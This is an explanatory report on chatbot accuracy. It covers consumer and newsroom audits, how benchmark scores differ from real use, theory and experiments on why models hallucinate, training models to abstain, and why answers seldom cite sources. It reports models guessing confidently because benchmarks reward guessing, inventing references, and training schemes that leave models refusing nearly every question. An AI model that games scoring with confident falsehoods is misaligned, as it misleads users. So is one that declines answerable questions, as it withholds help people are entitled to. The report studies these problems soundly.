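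The consumer organisation Which? found chatbot errors that would have cost people money or misled them about the law. Its *Can you trust AI?*, which draws on a September 2025 survey of users, reports that chatbots got the annual limit on tax-free savings in an ISA wrong. Copilot wrongly said that passengers are owed a full refund whenever an airline cancels or delays a flight. ChatGPT said travel insurance is compulsory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, but it is compulsory only for travellers who need a visa, which British residents do not. Perplexity scored highest in Which?'s test and Meta AI lowest. ChatGPT, which almost half of the AI users in the survey used, came second to last.

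### Why audits and test scores differ

Test scores can look far better than these results, even on news questions. *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a two-week experiment with six chatbots in February 2026. Each day, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's reports by six regional BBC services. The best three chatbots answered 94% to 96% correctly. Average accuracy was lower for the Hindi service, at 79%, than for the other five, at 89% to 91% each.

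When the researchers removed the list of possible answers, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points, which would take a score of 95% to about 79%. When they added a false detail to each question, the scores of four leading models fell from between 88% and 96% to between 19% and 70%. GPT-5 had the lowest score and Grok 4 the highest. Real users don't supply four possible answers, and they often misremember a name or start from a false premise. Multiple-choice scores therefore usually overstate how accurate a chatbot will be in practice, although the propaganda test suggests that some false premises are easy to catch.

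Length matters as well. A test such as AA-Omniscience asks for one fact, whereas an audit usually judges a whole answer that may contain a dozen or more. If an answer makes $n$ separate claims and each has a probability $e$ of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability of at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If an answer makes 15 claims and each independently has a 2.4% chance of being wrong, about 30% of answers would contain an error, which is the rate Forum AI found. In practice, errors tend to cluster because one bad source can affect several claims, so the share of wrong claims behind a 30% rate could be higher. Even so, a chatbot can get nearly every claim right and still make a mistake in many of its answers.

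How strictly judges mark answers can change a result more than the choice of chatbot does. In the EBU study, 17% of answers had a significant factual inaccuracy outside quotations and another 31% had a minor one, so the rate would have been 48% if the EBU had counted every inaccuracy, as Forum AI did. Saturn's failure rate would have been about 5% instead of 57% if it had counted only invented rules and outdated guidance.

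The choice of questions also affects the results. AA-Omniscience tests obscure facts, the BMJ Open researchers wrote prompts to bring out bad advice, and the EBU used what its audiences were searching for. Full Fact's two 2026 projects also used different kinds of questions. Its benchmark of civic questions found many reliable answers, while an earlier trial that asked models to assess false claims found dozens of major errors.

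Leaderboards usually feature a company's best model at its highest setting, which many users never see. In Saturn's audit, free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The worst free model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 82% of the time, and the best model overall, the paid Claude Opus 5, failed 39%. This gap limits how much someone who uses a free app can learn from a new record on a closed-book test.

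Questions about news pose an extra difficulty because the right answers change. Audits also go out of date, because companies replace the products while auditors are still checking answers. For example, the EBU tested free ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-4o, but ChatGPT had moved free users to a basic version of GPT-5 by 16 October 2025, five days before the EBU published its study.

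## Why do models guess, and can they be trained not to?

Many new models still guess at questions they would do better to decline. The best-known explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. Georgia Tech announced a later version for the journal Nature, titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

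According to this argument, pretraining produces a model that makes false statements even if every sentence it learned from was true. Post-training could then teach the model not to answer when it is unsure, but most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

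### Why true training text still leads to false statements

A program that always replies "I don't know" never makes an error, and neither does one that only recites true training text. But pretraining adjusts a model to match the probabilities of language in general, including sentences that aren't in the training text, and a model that spreads its probability over new sentences will put some of it on false ones. Kalai and colleagues work out how much by analyzing an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid.

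They call this task Is-It-Valid. Take a pile of statements, half drawn from the true training text and half picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. A language model can sort the pile without extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. Anything above a threshold counts as valid and anything else as an error. A model that sorts badly must also write badly:

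$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes a falsehood.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly when the threshold is $1/|\mathcal E|$.
- $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of valid statements and $|\mathcal E|$ the number of plausible falsehoods, which is usually far larger.
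- $\delta$ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's own writing that lies above the threshold and the share of true text that does.

The proof starts with the sorting error. Half of the pile is true and half false, so doubling this error gives the share of true text that the model rates too low plus the share of falsehoods that it rates too high. Each falsehood rated too high has a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, so the model's chance of writing one of them is at least their share of all falsehoods. True text rated too low falls at or below this threshold, and a calibrated model writes text there about as often as true text falls there. Valid statements contribute little to that output, with a total probability of at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$, because each has a probability of $1/|\mathcal E|$ or less, and falsehoods make up the rest.

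If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the best the model can do is give each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model sorts every date as an error. It is right about the 364 false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the pile, so the sorting error is ½. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. A model guessing among 365 dates is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

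The bound would not constrain a model if $\delta$ were large, but pretraining keeps it small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to everything above the threshold, multiplying all those probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions, and pretraining makes such adjustments. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining, and what happens to the errors afterwards depends on post-training.

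### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words but can get birthdays wrong, although they learned both from the same text. OpenAI's plain-language article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes this to the patterns in spelling, which birthdays lack. It uses pet photographs as an example. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it sees enough labelled pictures, but no number of pictures will let it work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

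For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the training text. They use the singleton rate, $sr = |S|/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $S$ is the set of questions that the text answers exactly once. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears 40 times, those of other well-known people appear 760 times in total, and those of 200 other people appear once each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, so we should expect the model to give a false date for at least about 20% of birthday questions.

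The model may still get those 200 birthdays right, because it may have memorised them. The once-seen facts matter because they indicate how many facts the text has missed. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements concern people who never come up again, then about a fifth of further questions of the same kind will concern people who are not in the text, and a calibrated model can only guess their birthdays.

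The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

Here $\min_c|\mathcal E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion training statements and $\delta$ at zero, the corrections total about one percentage point, so a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 19%. With a million statements, they total more than 12 points, and the minimum error rate drops to about 8%. The simple 20% rule therefore holds approximately only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model has an error rate barely above the singleton rate, so the rule is not overly pessimistic for those collections. In 2024, Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models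 Must Hallucinate*, but that version did not include questions or the answer "I don't know".

The general bound also covers errors not caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. Spelling it out probably helped R1 more than extra training text about the word would have helped V3.

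### Why tests reward a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, so even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

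OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a closed-book test. The first three columns below are percentages of the questions, and the others are scores per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if a wrong answer costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

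The older o4-mini scored two percentage points higher on accuracy but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting about 1/25 of a point for each wrong answer would reverse their ranking.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

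$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ a mistake costs $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points, and the expected score is $4p - 3$. An answer that is 90% likely to be right earns 0.6 points on average. At 75% it earns nothing, at 60% it loses 0.6, and a random birthday loses almost the full 3. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for this threshold as 2, but their own formula makes it 3.) A threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty 1, which is how AA-Omniscience calculates its net score.

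The American SAT once penalized wrong answers, as have several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, and that the best-known benchmarks should adopt this practice, including SWE-bench, a test of programming. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best when it is high and a less cautious one when it is low. If each question states the threshold, one model can score best at every threshold by adjusting how often it declines to answer. Testers can check whether a model adjusts by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates.

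### Known names and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found patterns of activity inside language models that depend on whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing. By strengthening or weakening these patterns, they could make a model refuse a question or invent an answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines why one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers some questions and declines others. The researchers traced how features, internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, strengthen or suppress one another as the model produces an answer. A "can't answer" feature is on by default whenever a user asks a question. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for a well-known name switch it off and the model answers "Basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin,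 an unfamiliar name, the feature stays on and the model declines. This behaviour comes from post-training. When the researchers gave the model only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no sign that this was a chat, it continued with "Pickleball".

The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous image-recognition paper that he had no part in. The features for a known name were weakly active and had suppressed the refusal. When the researchers damped those features, the model eventually declined to answer. They also caused the error deliberately by switching on the "known answer" features, which made the model answer that Batkin plays chess.

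This is good evidence that recognising a name can cause a false answer, but the explanation is incomplete. The researchers had to strengthen the features far beyond their usual level to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

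*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in ten open models from five families. For the first token of each reply, the study subtracted the highest score of any token that opens an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure", from the highest score of any other token. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering, and the sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On questions that had no answer, or whose answer was missing from the supplied text, the margin was still positive 27% of the time on average, ranging from 11% for one of the Qwen models to 41% for one of Google's small Gemma models.

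Yet the margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models did contain information about the difference. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of the components they examined. Components in the earlier layers push the model towards answering, and components in the later layers counteract this, often too weakly. Strengthening the later components even a thousandfold left the rate of unsupported answers largely unchanged, whereas strengthening the earlier ones tenfold almost eliminated refusals.

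The two accounts differ on what the models do by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default, though recognition can cancel the refusal, while the open models tend to answer unless a later signal overcomes that tendency. Differences in post-training or in the research methods could explain this. Both accounts suggest that a model can sometimes state a falsehood confidently despite having some internal sign that it doesn't know the answer. This is encouraging for training because developers can try to make better use of a signal that already exists.

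### How one error leads to another

Once a model has written a false statement, that statement is in its context window, and every later token depends on it. This can lead to further errors, which researchers call snowballing. For example, a model that begins a biography with the wrong profession is likely to describe a career that never happened.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured whether unsupported claims in long factual answers tend to follow one another. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, it was 1.71 times as likely. Part of this could reflect hard topics, on which every claim is more likely to be unsupported, but the effect remained when Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers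 that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

A second experiment tested the cause directly. While a model was writing, a stronger model scored its candidate tokens, and the software lowered the probability of those on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models from three families, which shows that some later errors come from how the answer unfolds rather than from missing knowledge alone. The method has little practical use, since anyone who can run the stronger model at every step could just use its answers.

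On one set of long answers, the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion weights, made far fewer errors than the smallest, although its error rate rose faster. Its rate went from 11% at the start to about 28% by the end, a relative rise of 153%, while the smallest model's went from 63% to about 72%, a relative rise of 14%. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but these figures do not support that if reliability means the number of errors. A reader of a long answer from a large model still has more reason to be wary of the end than of the beginning.

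Snowballing also makes errors harder to catch with semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' method, which samples several answers and flags those whose meaning varies. Chakrabarti found that the signal was roughly 30% weaker for later errors in a run than for the first one. Samples that build on the same false premise tend to agree.

### Disputes about the theory

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text is entirely true, which is not the case for any developer, and treat false text as an additional cause of model errors. Their minimum error rate still holds, because false text can only raise the rate, but false text limits what their confidence thresholds can fix. A model that has read a popular myth thousands of times may be 95% confident in it and will repeat it at any threshold below that. Post-training has reduced some errors of this kind, such as common misconceptions and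 conspiracy theories, by teaching the model better answers rather than by making it less confident.

Models can also answer questions incorrectly when they have all the relevant facts. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. Some models may still answer Einstein because his name appears so often next to "special relativity" in the training text. Error rates in eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of the errors occurred even though the model could correctly answer separate questions about the same facts.

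Hu and colleagues found the same kind of error in everyday choices. Many models recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away because they associate short distances with walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 such questions, Gemini made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182.

The general bound can account for these errors, since a model that reasons badly will also sort statements badly. The singleton rate can't explain them, because nothing is missing from the training text. A confidence threshold might not help either, since a model that overlooks the decisive word will probably still be confident in its answer. The tests don't show whether a threshold would help, because the model had to choose between two options, so its willingness to decline wasn't measured.

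Other theorists have argued that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Kalai and colleagues counter that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI likewise says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but that a model can decline to answer those.

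The counterexample is valid, but the bound above implies that a model without errors must be badly calibrated as a model of language, and the program with the database is useless for any question its makers did not foresee. The proofs and the reply are compatible. A finished chatbot can avoid false statements by declining to answer, and the dispute is over how many useful answers it must give up to do so.

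It is less certain that new scoring rules would change what companies build. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical", and the paper contains no experiment testing whether developers respond when a benchmark changes its scoring. AA-Omniscience has penalised wrong answers since late 2025, and a year later Google's leading model rarely guessed on it but Anthropic's still often did. OpenAI would expect a weak response to a single test, because hundreds of others still reward guessing. But the mixed result could also mean that companies differ in how much they value caution.

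### Teaching a model to decline

The most direct method is to show the model examples of declining. The difficulty is that the right example depends on the model, since a question that one model should decline may be easy for another. Developers therefore have to test the model first. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, describes earlier work that collected sets of answers to each question and taught the model when to prefer "I don't know". For the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, building an example could go like this:

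1. The developer asks the model for the title twenty times and compares the replies with the real one, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*.
2. Suppose that all twenty are wrong. One of them is "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which ChatGPT gave when Kalai and colleagues asked.
3. The developer stores the question with "I don't know" as the preferred reply and the invented title as the rejected one.
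4. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one.
5. For a question that the model nearly always gets right, such as the year of Einstein's birth, the pair is the other way round, with the correct year preferred and "I don't know" rejected.

Without the pairs in the last step, the model could learn to decline everything. Teaching it the missing title instead is also risky. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which training a model on new facts reduced hallucinations at first and increased them later.

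Developers can instead have the model answer questions and reward it according to the results. Giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing, as the benchmarks do. *KARL* (2026) reports that such rewards improved accuracy but stopped the model from ever abstaining. The obvious fix is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. According to *TIAR*, a 2025 study by Wei and colleagues used three-way rewards and cut hallucination rates by 19.1%.

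These rewards can also push a model too far. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the software compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose that a group of eight has six wrong answers and two admissions of ignorance. The average reward is −0.75, so each "I don't know" gets an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58, and the model learns to decline. Early in training, when the model gets many questions wrong, most of what it learns about abstaining comes from groups like this, and *KARL* found that it can end up declining nearly everything. When all eight replies are "I don't know", every reward equals the average, so every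 $A_i$ is zero and the model stops learning from the question.

Changing the penalty doesn't fix this. If a wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, the average and the standard deviation would both triple, and the values would again be +1.73 and −0.58. The penalty of $t/(1-t)$ therefore cancels out in groups without a correct answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) analyses such collapses and presents the result as a caveat to the programme of Kalai and colleagues. The "KL anchor", a term that normally keeps the model close to its starting point, can also stop working. A scoring rule that suits testing may therefore be a poor one for training.

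Several newer methods make the reward for declining depend on the question. *To Answer or to Abstain*, a 2026 paper on models that search the web, estimates the model's chance $p^*$ of answering each question correctly and sets the basic reward for declining at $1 - p^*$. Declining therefore earns 0.8 on a question the model would get right 20% of the time, but only 0.1 on one it would get right 90% of the time. The reward also depends on how often the model declines in each batch of answers. It falls towards −1 if the model declines far more often than its ability warrants, and rises towards 1 if it declines far too rarely.

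*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds a special stop token that the model can output at any point in its reasoning, so it doesn't have to decide at the start whether to attempt a problem. Stopping earns a fixed reward, which the developer can set higher to get more abstentions or lower to get fewer.

Another approach is to have the model state a confidence $q$ with its answer and to reward it when that confidence is accurate. Damani and colleagues did this in 2025 with the Brier score, a penalty of $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 if the stated confidence was 90%, but only 0.09 if it was 30%. If the true chance of being right is 30%, stating 30% gives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.57 for stating 90%.

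Training must also reward the model for right answers. Otherwise the model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. If a right answer earns $w$ points and the Brier penalty has a weight of $b$, an honest attempt with probability $p$ of being right, stated as its confidence, earns $p\,[w - b(1-p)]$ on average. This is more than the zero points for a deliberately wrong answer at every $p$ above zero only if $w$ is at least as large as $b$.

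### What declining costs

Even a perfectly calibrated model has to refuse some questions it could have answered correctly. If the confidence threshold for answering is 75%, it should decline whenever it is 60% sure. Over 100 such questions, it would avoid 40 false answers and give up 60 correct ones.

On hard questions, the trade-off can be much better than that. In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o4-mini and only 2 fewer right ones. Because they are different models, the 2-point difference is not an exact count of the right answers lost to caution, but most of the questions the newer model declined were evidently ones the older model got wrong.

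Some of the useful answers lost when models decline are to questions they could have answered correctly, and better use of the models' internal signals can reduce this loss. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small add-on program to read the components identified in their study and decide whether the model should answer. It made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did on their own, and cut refusals of answerable questions by a factor of 2.5. It also worked on test sets not used in its training and on larger models, with 27 to 35 billion weights, though all the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

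Commercial models still differ widely in this respect. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions, without search or reasoning. The questions were about invented people and things, events after the model's training, very obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. Each model's score combined how often it held back or hedged, how often it avoided an unqualified false answer and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy. Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models did almost perfectly when the answer was in the document.

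Models that declined to answer more often were not reliably better at stating their confidence accurately, though 14 models are too few to rule out a link. If the two skills are separate, a model trained to decline more often may still not be right about 90% of the time when it says "I'm 90% sure." Developers would have to train that skill separately, using a reward such as the Brier score.

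## Why do chatbots often answer without naming a source?

When a chatbot admits doubt, readers know to be careful, but they need a source to check the answer, and many chatbot answers don't link to one. If a model answers from what it learned in training, it has no source to give, because its weights don't record where a fact came from. A chatbot with a search tool could find a source, but it runs a search in response to only a minority of messages and cites only some of the pages it retrieves.

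### Why the weights keep no record

Each batch of pretraining text changes many of the same weights as the batch before it. No step in pretraining stores a document's address or links that address to the facts in the document.

Most facts also come from many documents. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), researchers inserted new facts into the training text of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each time the model processed a fact, the probability it gave to the right words rose, then fell as training moved on to other text. The model learned the fact through many of these small gains. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training text and the probability that an OLMo model recalls it. If a thousand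 pages give Claude Shannon's birthday, the model did not learn it from any single page.

A complete record of sources would not fit in the weights anyway. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. They measured this in models with up to 1.5 billion weights. If it also holds for OLMo-2-32B, which has 32 billion weights and learned from 3.2 billion documents, the capacity is

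$$\frac{32\times10^{9}\times 3.6\ \text{bits}}{3.2\times10^{9}\ \text{documents}} \approx 36\ \text{bits per document}$$

The average document has about 1,450 tokens. A serial number that distinguishes one document from 3.2 billion others takes 32 bits, so numbering the documents would leave the model almost no capacity for their contents. A record of sources for selected facts would need much less space, but ordinary pretraining doesn't create one. If a user asks where the model learned something, it can only predict a plausible reference, which is how fabricated references arise.

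### Tracing an answer back to training text

Anyone who has the training text can search it for the wording of an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for OLMo models. They first sorted every position in the training text by the tokens that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so the tool can look up a phrase without reading all 4.6 trillion tokens. It then processes each answer in four steps:

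1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training text.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer.

One tool searches a model's training text for phrases that appear in its answer, which takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool highlighted the phrase and showed web pages that contained it, so a reader could judge whether they were reliable. But the tool needs the full training text, which companies often keep secret.

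Liu and colleagues warn that the documents their tool finds shouldn't be read as causes of the answer or citations for it. Many pages may contain the Space Needle phrase, and deleting one would probably not change the answer. The model may also have learned the date from pages that word it differently.

Failing to find a match in the training text also proves little. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from their first half. They deleted every exact copy from the training text and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of the passages. Some of these passages had near-copies still in the text, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. With a stricter filter that also removed partial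 matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Small changes of wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of a piece of code first when its variables had been renamed, because every new name interrupts the match.

Influence functions are a more direct attempt to find causes. They estimate how the model's error on an answer $q$ would change if developers removed a training text $z$ and trained the model again:

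$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Each $\nabla L$ describes how the weights would have to change for the model to predict that text better, and $H^{-1}$ corrects for the error being more sensitive to some changes than to others. A training text gets a high score if it pushes the weights in the same direction as the answer does. The exact calculation takes far too much computation for a large model, so researchers use approximations. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reported that these performed poorly on a range of tasks.

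Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, got better results with a method called TrackStar. They applied it to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training text, which required an 87-terabyte index. TrackStar's top ten passages included at least one that stated the fact for 51.5% of the facts tested, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary keyword search. But when they trained the model a little further on the passages each method had found, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer more than 2.5 times as much as the keyword search's did.

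The passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence the model. For example, the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage that TrackStar ranked as most influential was about a different Alemayehu, a political science professor in California. The model may have inferred an Ethiopian city from the first name. If so, the passage would help explain the answer but would be useless as a citation.

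*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the most reliable test of cause is to change the training text, train the model again and see what happens. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence*, using small models trained on Wikipedia. They deleted every sentence that named both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, along with sentences that named only one part if it was not very common. Accuracy on facts that the text had covered fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model no longer answered 261 facts correctly, but it gained others when a tempting wrong answer disappeared from the text. Among the ten sentences that an influence function ranked highest for each fact, 19% named both parts and 66% named only one.

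In a similar experiment with Persian text, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found that a model still recalled 30.1% of the facts after researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact. Recall fell to 24.4%, about the level of the original English model, only after they deleted every sentence containing the subject. Larger models may depend less on such indirect evidence, since Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer.

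A company can still provide a source for a remembered fact by having the chatbot search for a page that states it. The page would support the claim even though the model didn't learn the fact there.

### The decision to search

In most current chatbots, the model decides whether to search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how often models do so, using chat histories donated by 613 people. The participants requested their histories from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek under European data protection law. The histories contain 171,264 conversations, with records of searches, results and links.

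ChatGPT searched in 42,273 of 690,754 turns, or about 6%. A turn is one message from the user and the reply. The rate was 5.6% for Grok, 4.8% for DeepSeek and 2.6% for Claude. These are averages over histories that go back as far as 2023 for ChatGPT. The share has risen on all four platforms, so the current rates are probably higher. Questions about travel, weather and shopping led to searches most often, and those about programming, mathematics and language least often. Reasoning models searched more than other models.

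Because users of different chatbots ask different things, Amani and colleagues also sent the same 1,000 messages from the ChatGPT histories to one model from each company through its developer interface. Half of the messages had originally led to a search, so the results do not show how often the models search in ordinary use. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the factual accuracy of the answers from 1 to 5.

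| Model | Messages it searched for, of 1,000 | Accuracy with search | Same messages, search off | Messages it chose not to search for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

GPT-5.3-chat searched in response to 14% of the messages and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 83%. Claude must therefore have searched for at least 325 of the 500 messages that ChatGPT had originally answered without searching, while GPT-5.3-chat did not search for at least 360 of the 500 that had originally led to a search. Claude's rate in the experiment was about 30 times its rate in the donated histories. One likely reason is that the experiment used only the first message of each conversation, and many later messages in a real chat only ask for changes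 to an earlier answer. The app may also give the model different instructions.

To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model, the researchers gave each model the others' rules on when to search. They took these rules from outsiders' published reconstructions of three OpenAI system prompts. Under its own rules, o4-mini should "err on the side of over-browsing". The rules for GPT-5.3-chat list nine reasons to search, including information that can change, medical or legal questions and requests for sources. They also list cases where it should not search, such as greetings, creative writing and translation of text the user has supplied.

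o4-mini searched in response to 634 of the 1,000 messages with its own rules and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's rules. GPT-5.3-chat's count rose only from 140 to 169 when it received o4-mini's rules, and GPT-4.1-mini's stayed between 407 and 440 whichever rules it had. Instructions affected how often the models searched, but the choice of model had a larger effect, since o4-mini searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat when both followed the same rules.

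Search improved accuracy for three of the four models. Claude, which searched most, scored slightly lower with search, although its answers became more complete. The differences between models may be unreliable, because the judge's accuracy scores came within one point of the human verdict on only 67% of 30 sampled answers.

Every model scored highest on the messages it answered without using search. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising when they don't need to search. That is plausible, but these messages may have been easier, and the researchers didn't test whether searching would have improved the answers.

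Models sometimes fail to search when they should. *Look It Up* (2025) tested four models on 288 questions that required current information from the web. GPT-5-mini searched the web on 87.5% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 93.9%, with GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in between. The models answered the rest, between about 1 in 16 and 1 in 8, from memory.

### Pages retrieved but not cited

A chatbot that searches may not credit every page its answer draws on. The table shows averages from the donated histories for turns in which the chatbot searched.

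| Platform | Pages retrieved per answer | Links cited per answer | Share of retrieved pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28 | 4.0 | 13% |
| Claude | 17 | 3.5 | 20% |
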